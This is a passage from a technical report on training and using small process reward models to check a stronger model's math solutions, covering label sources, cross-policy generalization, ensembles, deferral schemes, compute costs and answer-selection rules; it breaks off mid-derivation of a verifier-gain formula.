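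The evidence from policy training is a little stronger. The 2B model was a better completer than the 9B model for both the 2B and the 9B policy. Both completers fell behind the policies after a few updates, but the verifiers trained on the completers' labels kept helping.

These results don't measure how well the verifiers check steps. Setlur and colleagues explicitly want scores that help a policy reach the right answer, even if that means rewarding a trivial or wrong step. Such a score can be useful for search but a poor guide to whether a step is correct.

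### Verifiers on another model's solutions

Even with good labels, a verifier may do badly on solutions unlike its training data. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested PRMs with policies that hadn't written their training solutions. The table shows the results on MATH500 as search sampled more solutions.

| Verifier | Source of its training steps | Checking Llama-3.1-8B | Checking Qwen2.5-7B |
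|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Mistral-7B | Worse than majority vote | Poor |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Mistral-7B | Worse than majority vote | Poor |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | DeepSeekMath-7B | Worse than majority vote | Poor |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Llama-2 and Qwen2-Math | Improved | Improved |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Improved | Improved |

Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs generalize poorly across policies and tasks, but the results only partly fit this explanation. The Qwen2.5-Math verifier worked well on Llama's solutions, so a verifier can sometimes work well even when its training steps all came from other models, in this case Qwen models. Both RLHFlow verifiers were built from Llama-3.1-8B, yet they did badly on that model's solutions, so sharing a base model with the policy is not enough. The better verifiers also score higher on general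 tests of step checking, so their overall quality probably explains some of the gap.

The two RLHFlow verifiers give cleaner evidence of a length bias, because they share a base model and differ in their training solutions. The DeepSeekMath solutions were about 1.4 times as long as the Mistral ones (333 tokens to 237), and their steps were 1.25 times as long. With the same search budget, the same policy wrote nearly twice as many tokens when guided by the verifier trained on the longer solutions. In one case, the verifier trained on Mistral's solutions gave high scores to short responses, which led to a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the verifiers learned to prefer the lengths they saw in training, but they didn't test this by training on solutions of controlled length.

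A stronger policy is likely to differ from the training data in several such ways at once. Wu and colleagues used their 7B verifier, DuaShepherd, to choose among 64 solutions from each of three generators. DuaShepherd scores each step for correctness and for its potential to reach the answer, then multiplies the two scores. The generators also have 7 billion parameters each, so they differ in strength but not in size. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, in percent.

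| Generator | One solution | Majority vote | Verifier's choice | Verifier's lead | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.6 | 36.2 | 52.6 | +16.4 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 41.2 | 55.6 | 62.2 | +6.6 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.0 | 84.0 | 82.4 | −1.6 | 89.0 |

The verifier's lead over majority vote shrinks as the generator gets stronger. With the strongest generator, the verifier scores 1.6 points below majority vote, but that is only eight problems, so the two are about equal.

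Wu and colleagues blame outdated training solutions. They noticed the Qwen solutions contain a lot of Chinese text and garbled characters, which the training data lacks. They expect training on solutions from a model closer to the generator would help, but did not try it.

Part of the decline occurs simply because a stronger generator leaves less room for improvement. A perfect verifier could beat majority vote by 38.8 points with Mistral-7B, but by only 5.0 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This doesn't explain the whole decline, because the share of the possible gain that the verifier captured also fell, from 42% with Mistral-7B to 22% with DeepSeekMath-7B and to zero with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The rest could come from unfamiliar solutions or from the subtler errors that Zhou and colleagues found strong generators make. This experiment can't separate the two.

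Wang and colleagues saw a similar decline with a single policy. They trained Mistral-7B with a verifier's scores as the reward, then used the same verifier to choose among 256 of its solutions. The verifier beat majority vote on MATH500 by 2.2 points before this training but trailed it by 1.2 points afterwards. They concluded that the verifier was no longer good enough for the improved policy. The training could also have taught the policy to make errors that the verifier accepts. In a separate test with models of different sizes, a small verifier also did worse than majority vote on a larger generator's solutions.

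### Training on easy problems and checking hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues found in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) that a verifier can extend to problems harder than those it was trained on, although the mismatch results suggest that it works only near its training data. They treated levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, then trained generators and verifiers on only the easy problems, using Llemma models with 7 and 34 billion parameters. The verifiers learned to judge both the steps and the final answer, using labels from the easy part of the human-labelled data.

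They then sampled 1,024 solutions to each test problem and chose an answer by majority vote, best-of-N or a vote weighted by each solution's verifier score. The table shows the percentage of hard problems solved.

| Generator | Verifier | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 19.2 | 24.1 | 19.9 |
| 7B | 34B | 19.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| 34B | 7B | 26.4 | 30.7 | 24.4 |
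| 34B | 34B | 26.4 | 32.6 | 27.0 |

The third row pairs a small verifier with a stronger generator. The 7B verifier was trained without labelled solutions to hard problems, but its scores raised the 34B generator's accuracy by 4.3 points, about 70% of the gain from a 34B verifier. The scores helped only when used to weight votes. Choosing the single solution the verifier scored highest was 2 points less accurate than not using the verifier.

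Sun and colleagues report that the verifiers help more on hard problems than on easy ones, which is true in relative terms. With two 7B models, the weighted vote raised accuracy by about a quarter of its starting value on hard problems and by a ninth on easy ones. In percentage points, the gain was smaller on hard problems (4.9) than on easy ones (6.4).

Using the verifier to train a policy gave less evidence of generalization. The best 7B policy trained this way solved 34.0% of all test problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model that had supervision at every level. But most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems, it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or three more problems out of 262.

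A test on programming problems was consistent with the voting results. Sun and colleagues trained an outcome verifier only on introductory problems and used it to choose among 16 programs from a 34B generator. The share of interview-level problems that the generator fully solved rose from 6.0% to 10.7%.

These results show that labels on problems people can check may be useful on problems they can't check. If so, experts supervising a strong policy could reliably label the easier part of its work and leave the rest to the verifier. But the experiment changed only the difficulty of the problems. The generators and verifiers both learned from the same model's solutions to the same easy problems, so the style of the steps probably stayed much the same. The generators trained on easy problems also scored within about one point, on average, of those trained on all levels of this data, which suggests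 that the hard problems were not far out of range. The study therefore doesn't show that a verifier can handle a stronger policy that writes in an unfamiliar way.

Wu and colleagues compared label types and found that a verifier trained on human labels from MATH problems still scored above 50 on Olympiad-level problems, while one trained on completions scored below 10. Labels for whether a step is correct seem to extend to harder problems better than labels for whether a weak model could finish from that step.

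### Labels from repeated checking

Human labels are expensive, and labeling steps from completions requires a known answer. Rahman and colleagues need neither, because they have a language model check each step several times. Qwen2.5-14B wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and the larger and newer Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times. A majority vote decided each step's label. They then picked one written check that agreed with the vote on every step and used it as a training example for a 14B verifier.

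A label produced this way doesn't depend on whether a completer can finish the solution, so a good but difficult step can get the right label as long as the checking model can follow it. The method also works on problems without a known answer.

Giving the checking model the correct answer made its labels slightly less useful for training. Verifiers that output only labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench when their training labels were made with reference answers and 67.5 when they were made with repeated checks. The gap was 2.5 points for verifiers that also explain their labels. Rahman and colleagues explain that the reference makes the model focus on the outcome, so it approves flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejects sound ones when it is wrong.

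To test the labels, Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with a single check on 76% of steps and with the vote on 89%. If each of the 16 checks were right 76% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the vote would be right about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the model often makes the same mistake in most of its checks, which voting can't fix. Some of the disagreements may also be errors by the human labellers.

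The main experiment used a checking model stronger than the generator, which isn't possible when the generator is the strongest model available. In the closest test of that case, Qwen2.5-14B labeled its own solutions. With voting, the resulting verifier scored only 1.3 points below the one trained on reference-guided labels from the 32B model. But ProcessBench consists of solutions by models from 2024, so this result doesn't show how well such a verifier would detect errors made by a much stronger model.

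### A 2026 pipeline for a small verifier

Together, these results suggest how a developer might train a small verifier for a stronger policy in 2026:

1. Sample the training solutions from the policy itself, so that the verifier learns from its style, step lengths and errors.
2. Have the strongest model available check every step several times, and take a vote. If the problem has a known answer, completions can provide a second opinion, preferably from a model that succeeds from some steps and fails from others.
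3. Drop the steps on which the two kinds of label disagree. Liu and colleagues credit similar filtering for the robustness of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose makers used a language model to remove wrong steps that had been marked correct. Different ways of turning its step scores into a final answer changed its accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 4 points for Skywork-PRM-7B.
4. Have experts label a sample of the policy's steps, to find the mistakes that repeated checks share.
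5. Train the small verifier, and compare it with a majority vote on new solutions from the policy.
6. Repeat the process as the policy improves.

Repeating the process may not be enough, since the verifiers in *SAPO* became worse at choosing answers over several such rounds.

The weakest part of this pipeline is the labelling in step 2. If the policy is the strongest model available, either it or a weaker model has to label its solutions. *Verification Mirage* found that models are especially likely to accept their own wrong answers, and a small verifier trained on such labels would learn to accept them too. A weaker model from another family might not accept the same wrong answers, but it would miss more of the subtle errors.

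Expert labels on easier problems could partly replace the policy's own judgements. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a verifier trained on such labels would still be useful on harder problems, but none of these studies tests this with a policy much stronger than the verifier. A suitable test would have experts label the policy's steps on problems they can check reliably, train the small verifier on those labels, and measure its step accuracy on harder problems that the same policy attempted. Comparing it with a second verifier, trained on an older model's steps with the same problems and experts, would show how much of the failure comes from the mismatch.

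## Making up for size with more checking

Besides improving the training data, a developer can compensate for a verifier's small size by spending more computation on each solution. The verifier can write longer checks or judge the same solution under several prompts. Several verifiers can also vote, and a system can send doubtful answers to a stronger check.

### Longer written checks

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, turned open reasoning models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters into step verifiers called ThinkPRM. They needed very little data:

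1. QwQ-32B-Preview checked solutions from the human-labelled data of Lightman and colleagues, writing a critique and a verdict for each step.
2. Khalifa and colleagues kept a check only if it had the right format, every verdict matched the human label, and it ran to at most 4,096 tokens. Only about a fifth of the checks met the first two conditions.
3. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which contain about 8,000 step labels, and trained each model to imitate them. The 14B model took an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

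The table shows F1 on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, and how often a check ended without a usable verdict.

| Base model | F1 before | F1 after | No verdict before | No verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 5.4 | 75.7 | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| 7B | 45.7 | 74.0 | 20.9% | 1.4% |
| 14B | 67.8 | 85.7 | 18.6% | 2.3% |
| 32B | 55.5 | 73.2 | 10.9% | 7.9% |

Some of the gain comes from the models learning to finish their checks. Before training, they often looped, ran out of space or tried to solve the problem instead of judging the solution. Oddly, the 1.5B model did better after training than the 7B and 32B models. Khalifa and colleagues found the 32B model hard to train with their method, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so this result isn't evidence that size is irrelevant.

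These scores aren't comparable with the ProcessBench scores elsewhere in this report. They measure a single yes-or-no judgment of the whole solution, and random guessing scores 32.7 on Omni-MATH but would score 50 on balanced F1.

The fairest comparison between ThinkPRM and a scalar-score model starts both from the same 14B base. Khalifa and colleagues trained a scalar PRM from that base on all 712,000 human step labels, about 90 times as many as ThinkPRM used, and ThinkPRM still scored higher on ProcessBench. On 200 Omni-MATH problems, they extended ThinkPRM's checking with phrases such as "Let's verify again", and its lead over the scalar PRM reached 15 points.

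In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added code to the written checks. Their verifier analyses a step in words, writes a short Python program to test it, and receives the program's output before giving its verdict. In one example, a solution rewrote cos 86° as sin 2° instead of sin 4°. The written analysis approved the step, but the program compared cos 86° with sin 2° and printed "False", which made the verifier reconsider.

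The training data came from 7,500 MATH problems. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the solutions, and a completer finished each partial solution 32 to 128 times, with more attempts on harder problems. Zhao and colleagues labelled a step correct if the completer's success rate after the step was at least 80% of its rate before. QwQ-32B then wrote the analyses and programs and labelled the steps itself. The researchers discarded any solution in which the two sets of labels disagreed on a step. This removed about half of the data and left 23,000 examples, on which they trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

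The table gives average balanced F1 for first-error identification on ProcessBench. The last column averages the scores from eight separate checks.

| Verifier | Written checking | One check | Eight checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-1.5B | Yes | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | Yes | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | Yes | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| 7B model trained on GenPRM's labels | No | 60.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | No | 73.5 | – |
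| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | No | 78.3 | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Yes | 61.9 | – |

Zhao and colleagues report that the 1.5B model beats GPT-4o and the 7B model beats the 72B PRM, but both claims are true only with eight checks. The 1.5B model's lead also depends on the harder collections. On grade-school problems it scored 51.3 and GPT-4o scored 79.2, because the 1.5B model found the first error in only 35% of the flawed solutions.

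Written analysis accounts for most of the improvement. With eight checks, a 7B model trained to write only analyses scored 78.8, one trained to write only code scored 69.6, and the full version scored 80.5. The labelling rule mattered less. With one check, any-success labels gave 73.2, two points below the 80% rule.

Longer checking has limits too. Size still helps up to a point: going from 1.5B to 7B added about 17 points, while going from 7B to 32B added about two. A long check can also be a sign of error. Before training, the 14B base model's accurate checks tended to stay under 3,000 tokens, while its inaccurate ones clustered at 7,000 to 8,000. Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that once ThinkPRM marks one step wrong, it is more likely to mark later steps wrong even when they are correct.

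The larger uncertainty is whether these gains hold when the model being checked is stronger, since Hard2Verify includes neither ThinkPRM nor GenPRM. Universal-PRM-7B, a scalar PRM, scored 74.3 on ProcessBench, about the same as GenPRM-7B with one check, but 26.0 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

Results on Hard2Verify give some evidence that more checking can make up for size. Between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, gpt-oss-20B gains 11 points of step-level balanced F1. That is about three times its remaining gap to gpt-oss-120B, a model six times its size. Pandit and colleagues also tried using the extra computation for a majority vote over several short checks, but that did not help.

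### Several prompts

The 12 error-finding prompts in Naik and colleagues' proof study caught nearly every error but rejected too many correct proofs, so the team ran a second search to improve balanced accuracy. Claude Code revised the prompts and the voting rule over 30 rounds, with gpt-oss-120B as the verifier and the same 200 proofs for tuning. The team then chose the best combination using 400 other proofs.

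The winning ensemble makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialized prompts. The specialized prompts include step-by-step checking, a check that each conclusion follows, a check on the use of theorems, and an adversarial reading. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it, so five of the specialized prompts can reject a proof even if all five general calls accept it.

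Compared with each model's best single prompt, the ensemble improved balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and self-consistency by up to 15.9. It helped all four open models, although the search had used only one of them. Qwen3.5-35B gained the most. On ProofBench, its balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, a gain of 9.7 points, which is slightly more than the stated maximum. Its self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. It scored higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in balanced accuracy on this dataset.

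But in this comparison the small model gets 12 calls and the closed models get one. The closed models might also improve with 12 calls, so the result shows only that a small model with an ensemble can match a large model without one.

Voting over short checks on Hard2Verify did not help because, as with the repeated checks by Rahman and colleagues, voting can't fix a mistake that the verifier makes nearly every time. The ensemble did help because a different prompt can direct the verifier's attention elsewhere.

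An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the verifier objects to 10% of correct proofs with the general prompt and 20% with each specialized prompt. Some errors are visible with the general prompt, and the verifier objects to them 70% of the time. Others are hidden, and it objects to them only 10% of the time, the same rate as for correct proofs. With each specialized prompt, it objects to both kinds of error 60% of the time. The table shows how often a proof is rejected if calls are independent and rejection requires at least five objections out of 12.

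| Proof | One general check | 12 general checks | 5 general + 7 specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Flawed, visible error | 70% | 99% | 97% |
| Flawed, hidden error | 10% | 0.4% | 56% |

Repeating the general prompt almost eliminates mistakes on visible errors and correct proofs, but it makes hidden errors even less likely to be caught. No voting rule can fix this, because the general prompt's objections don't distinguish hidden errors from correct proofs. The ensemble catches more than half of the hidden errors but raises a few more false alarms.

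In GenPRM's results, voting made the 1.5B verifier miss more errors on grade-school problems. One check found the first error in 37.0% of flawed solutions, while eight combined checks found it in 34.8%. Voting also raised the share of error-free solutions the model accepted from 92.7% to 97.4%. On the other three collections, voting raised both rates. Voting can help even when a single check finds fewer than half of the first errors. On Omni-MATH, the 1.5B model found 45.2% of them with one check and 51.3% with eight. An average catch rate can combine errors that the model nearly always sees with others that it nearly never does.

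The voting rule may also matter. Suppose a verifier objects to 30% of flawed proofs and 5% of correct ones, and repeated checks are independent. With 12 checks, rejecting a proof when a majority object catches only 4% of the flawed proofs. Rejecting it when at least three object catches 75% of them and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct ones. Weak verifiers on Hard2Verify accept nearly everything, so a majority rule works poorly for them. The ensemble is slightly stricter than a majority rule because it passes a proof only if two thirds of the calls accept it.

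The two findings therefore don't conflict. They also come from different tasks, one at the step level and the other at the solution level. The ensemble's gains can't show how much each ingredient contributes, because going from one prompt to the ensemble changes the number of calls, the prompts and the voting rule at once.

### Several verifiers

Different models may have different blind spots, just as different prompts do. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) built Weaver, a method that combines existing verifiers. Their collection of 33 includes reward models and prompted judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each scores whole answers, so the results are solution-level.

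The verifiers differ by up to 37.5 percentage points in their success at picking answers, and a plain average gives the worst as much influence as the best. Weights fitted on a large labelled dataset beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points. Fitting them on only 1% of the labels lowered accuracy by 20.1% on average. Weaver therefore uses how often the verifiers agree to estimate how good each one is.

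First, it converts every score to accept or reject and drops verifiers that look too unreliable. It then assumes that, once we know whether an answer is correct, one verifier's mistakes reveal nothing about another's. Under this assumption, two good verifiers agree more often than chance, because the truth influences both:

excess agreement = p(1 − p) × (TPR₁ + TNR₁ − 1) × (TPR₂ + TNR₂ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers that are correct, and excess agreement is how often both verifiers accept, minus the product of their separate acceptance rates. A verifier's term in brackets is 0 if it guesses and 1 if it is perfect.

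Suppose half of the answers are correct, so p(1 − p) is 0.25, and the excess agreement is 0.10 between verifiers A and B, 0.04 between A and C, and 0.025 between B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels B and C and leaves 0.16, which is p(1 − p) times the square of A's term. A's term is therefore the square root of 0.64, or 0.8, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 75% for B and 60% for C. Given p, it needs no labelled answers. Weaver solves equations like these for all pairs at once, and estimates p from a labelled sample of about 1% of the data, often just five to ten questions.

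Weaver then combines the votes using these estimates. If each verifier's TPR equals its TNR, an acceptance from A multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), one from B by 3 and one from C by 1.5. A rejection divides the odds by the same number. Starting from even odds, if A accepts an answer and B and C reject it, the odds become 9 ÷ 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2, or 2 to 1, so the answer is probably correct, although a simple majority would reject it.

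With Llama-3.3-70B as the generator, the answers Weaver chose were right 87.7% of the time on average across reasoning and mathematics tasks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues consider this comparable to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that averaged 86.7% in one of their comparisons and 88.2% in another. Compared with taking the first answer, Weaver did 14.5% better for 70B generators and 17.9% better for 8B ones. It also beat a plain average of the verifiers' scores by 17.1% and a majority vote by 13.5%.

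This is weaker evidence for small verifiers than the title suggests, because "weak" here means imperfect more than small. Several of the verifiers are about as large as the 70B generator, and many are far larger than the 8B one. These averages don't show how well an ensemble of only 7B verifiers would work with a 70B generator.

The independence assumption is also doubtful when the generator is strong. Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all of their verifiers missed more errors as the generator got stronger, so shared mistakes are likely. If several verifiers accept the same convincing wrong answers, they agree more often. The method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it would give the most weight to the verifiers that share these mistakes.

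Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 400-million-parameter model to imitate their combined scores. They report that it keeps 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy, a loss of about one point, and cuts the computation for verification by up to 99.97%. The model has less than a hundredth of the generator's parameters. Because it learned from the ensemble's scores, it should make the same kinds of mistakes as the ensemble. It would probably also need retraining when the generator changes, since PRMs can do badly on unfamiliar solutions.

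### Handing doubtful answers to a stronger check

Combining verifiers spends the same effort on every answer. The scheme in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* spends more only where the weak verifier is unsure. It assigns a cost to each possible action and chooses the cheapest. Let w be the weak verifier's calibrated score, so that an answer scored 0.9 is correct 90% of the time. Measure everything in units of one strong check:

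- Accepting costs (1 − w) × the cost of accepting a wrong answer.
- Rejecting costs w × the cost of rejecting a correct answer.
- Asking the strong verifier costs 1.

Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as running 20 strong checks, and rejecting a correct one is as bad as running five. If w is the estimated probability that the answer is correct, accepting it has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − w) strong checks, which is less than one check when w is above 0.95. Rejecting it has an expected loss of 5 × w, which is less than one check when w is below 0.20. Answers with w between these thresholds go to the strong verifier.

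| Weak score | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of strong check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | Defer |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.5 | 1 | Reject |

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and the weak verifier scores 75 of the 100 at 0.98, ten at 0.50 and 15 at 0.10. The system makes ten strong checks and, on average, accepts 1.5 wrong answers and rejects 1.5 correct ones. The total cost is 30 + 10 + 7.5 = 47.5, less than half the cost of checking everything.

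A small verifier judging a strong policy may violate the calibration assumption in the most harmful way, by giving wrong steps high scores. Weak verifiers on Hard2Verify accept most wrong steps, and any they score highly never reach the strong check. Written checking may make this worse. Khalifa and colleagues note that scores taken from the probability of "yes" cluster near 0 and 1. Averaging several checks would produce more intermediate scores, at least for errors that the verifier catches some of the time.

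The method therefore doesn't rely on calibration in practice. It also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong verifier and adjusts its thresholds based on the results. Suppose the target is to accept at most 5% of wrong answers. When the strong verifier finds a wrong answer that scored above the acceptance threshold, the threshold rises by 0.95 units. When it finds one that scored below, the threshold falls by 0.05 units. These changes balance when one wrong answer in 20 scores above the threshold. Confident cases get more weight in this update because the system checks only a few of them.

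The resulting guarantee holds for any sequence of questions and any weak verifier, apart from a margin that matters for short sequences. A poor weak verifier therefore mainly sends more answers to the strong verifier, because the thresholds move apart. But the guarantee assumes that the strong verifier is always right. The method is designed for a person or code execution in that role, and a larger language model is a less reliable substitute. GPT-5 rejects 79% of the incorrect steps on Hard2Verify, so if it were the strong verifier, about a fifth of the wrong steps that reach it could still get through.

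### When longer checking costs more than a larger model

Suppose computation is roughly proportional to a model's size times the number of tokens it writes. A small verifier then uses more computation than a larger one once it writes more tokens by a factor greater than the ratio of their sizes. A 72B model is about 10.3 times the size of a 7B model, so if the 72B model writes a 300-token check, the 7B model can write about 3,100 tokens before it uses more computation.

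GenPRM writes an average of 2,771 tokens to check one solution to a MATH problem, 4,113 for a 2024 AIME problem and 4,877 for a problem from Minerva Math, a set of university-level questions. A single check by the 7B version would therefore take slightly less compute than the brief 72B check on MATH and more on the other two. Eight checks would take about seven times as much compute as the 72B check on MATH.

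A scalar PRM does the briefest checking, because it only reads the problem and solution. The next table compares GenPRM with the 72B PRM, assuming that a problem and its solution total 500 tokens, that reading a token takes as much compute as writing one, and that all sizes of GenPRM write 2,771 tokens per check.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-1.5B, one check | 57.3 | 0.14 |
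| GenPRM-7B, one check | 75.2 | 0.6 |
| GenPRM-1.5B, eight checks | 63.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 1 |
| GenPRM-32B, one check | 77.6 | 2.9 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight checks | 80.5 | 4.4 |

By this estimate, GenPRM-7B beats the 72B PRM only by using more than four times the computation. With a single check, it uses less computation but scores three points lower. Generating a token usually takes more compute time than reading one, because a model generates tokens one after another but can read many at once. If generating a token takes four times as long as reading one, even a single check by GenPRM-7B takes about 2.3 times as much compute time as the 72B PRM.

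For mixture-of-experts models, the size that matters for computation is the number of active parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B activate about 3.6 and 5.1 billion per token, a ratio of only 1.4. The 20B model at its highest reasoning setting probably writes far more than 1.4 times as many tokens as the 120B model at its lowest, and so needs more computation. But it needs much less memory and can therefore run on cheaper hardware.

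The compute used for checking could instead go to sampling more solutions from the policy. Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with a majority vote that used the same total compute. The two were about equal at small budgets, and ThinkPRM did better at larger ones. Their generators had 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a much larger policy, each extra solution takes more compute while the small verifier's check takes the same amount, so checking should become worthwhile sooner.

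Deferral saves money when the larger model also has to write a long check. If a 7B check costs 1 unit and an equally long 72B check costs about 10, sending a tenth of the answers to the larger model brings the average to about 2. Checking with the small model first saves money as long as the share of answers it settles alone is greater than the ratio of its cost to the larger model's. A 12-call ensemble of 7B checks would not save money, because it costs more than the single 72B check it is meant to avoid.

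## Choosing answers and guiding search with a smaller verifier

The rule a system uses to pick an answer from a verifier's scores determines how much damage a wrong score can do, so the same small verifier can lower accuracy under one rule and raise it under another.

### Turning step scores into a solution score

A system has to turn a PRM's step scores into a single score for each solution before it can compare whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores. Liu and colleagues tested taking the lowest, the last or the average step score.

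If a solution is scored by its lowest step score, one false alarm can give a correct solution a low score. If a verifier gives a low score to 5% of correct steps, a correct five-step solution has a 23% chance of containing at least one low score, and a correct 20-step solution has a 64% chance. By contrast, a single error barely changes the average in a long solution: 19 steps at 0.97 and one at 0.10 average 0.93. The last step's score is a good summary only if the verifier takes earlier errors into account when scoring later steps. A verifier that judges each step on its local logic can give the final step a high score even though an earlier mistake has made the solution wrong.

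No selection rule can make up for scores that are wrong on the steps that matter. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a PRM scored a correct simplification of √242, giving 0.53 to the step that reaches 11√2 and 0.46 to the final line. Another problem has a right triangle with its right angle at E, EF = 7 and sin D = 0.7, and asks for DE. Since sin D = EF/DF, DF is 10 and DE is √51, about 7.1. The solution mistook DE for the hypotenuse and answered 10, but the PRM gave the faulty step 0.90 and the final answer 0.99. A system that rejected any solution with a step below 0.5 would discard the correct solution and keep the wrong one.

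Liu and colleagues found such failures even on MATH, the source of the PRMs' training problems, so unfamiliar problems can't be the only cause.

### Best-of-N, votes and search

Suppose a policy answers the fraction problem from the start ten times. The right answer is 14, and these are invented scores.

| Final answer | Solutions | Scores | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
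| 7 | 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A majority vote picks 7 and best-of-N picks 21. A *weighted vote*, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, picks 14.

Best-of-N is fragile because a single overrated solution can decide the outcome, and larger pools are more likely to contain one. If one wrong solution in 200 outscores every correct one, there is a 5% chance of finding at least one among ten wrong solutions and a 39% chance among 100. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with a 6B verifier rose until the pool reached 400 solutions per problem and then fell, which they attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the answers of several top-ranked solutions helped. The best number of solutions to include was three to five in a pool of 100 and about 30 in a pool of 3,200. Wang and colleagues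 found that larger pools reduced accuracy with 7B verifiers but increased it with 70B ones.

A weak verifier does less harm in a weighted vote. If it simply accepts or rejects, the right answer wins when

votes for the right answer ÷ votes for the leading wrong answer > false acceptance rate ÷ TPR

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, or 1 − TNR. If the verifier accepts everything, the right-hand side is 1, as in an ordinary majority vote. With a TPR of 0.9 and a false acceptance rate of 0.32, the right answer needs only 36 votes for every 100 that the wrong answer gets. With a false acceptance rate of 0.83, it needs 92. The verifier makes the vote less accurate when it accepts the most common wrong answer more often than the right one, and a wrong answer that many samples share may be the kind that looks convincing.

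Liu and colleagues compared the rules on MATH-500 (the set called MATH500 above) with two 7B verifiers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Step scores combined by | Skywork, best-of-N | Skywork, weighted vote | Qwen2.5-Math, best-of-N | Qwen2.5-Math, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 83.0 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| Last | 84.4 | 87.0 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Average | 85.8 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 87.6 |

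A majority vote scored 86.8 in the Skywork comparison and 87.6 in the Qwen2.5-Math one. No combination beat it by more than 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500. With Skywork, best-of-N did worse than the vote under all three rules, by up to 19 problems. A majority vote uses no verifier scores, so the difference between the two votes probably means the verifiers had already shaped the solutions by guiding a search. They may have helped there without improving the final choice.

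In *beam search*, the verifier chooses among steps while the policy is still writing. With a budget of 16 and a width of four, the policy writes 16 first steps, the verifier keeps the best four, the policy writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions end. Diverse verifier tree search, a variant, splits the budget into separate beam searches so that one misjudged step can't eliminate every line of reasoning.

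A false rejection does more harm in search than anywhere else, because the policy never finishes that solution and no later vote can choose it. If a verifier has a 5% chance of dropping the only good line of reasoning at each of ten steps, that line survives all ten about 60% of the time. False acceptances also build up, because every surviving line may continue from the same bad step.

Liu and colleagues' results fit this. Search usually did worse than best-of-N with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow verifiers, which had been trained on steps from models other than the one generating the answers, and better with the stronger Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math verifiers. Across verifiers, accuracy on MATH rose roughly with the logarithm of step-checking skill, so each further improvement in checking raised accuracy by less.

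### When a verifier's gain is positive

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure a verifier by what it adds to a particular generator. Suppose that a system samples solutions until the verifier accepts one. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is the verifier's *precision*, and

verifier gain = precision − generator's accuracy

Let p be the generator's accuracy and F the false acceptance rate. The verifier accepts a share A = p × TPR + (1 − p) × F of all solutions, and p × TPR of them are both correct and accepted. Precision is therefore p × TPR ÷ A, and the gain is

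p × TPR ÷ A − p = p × (TPR − A) ÷ A = p × (1 − p) × (TPR − F) ÷ A

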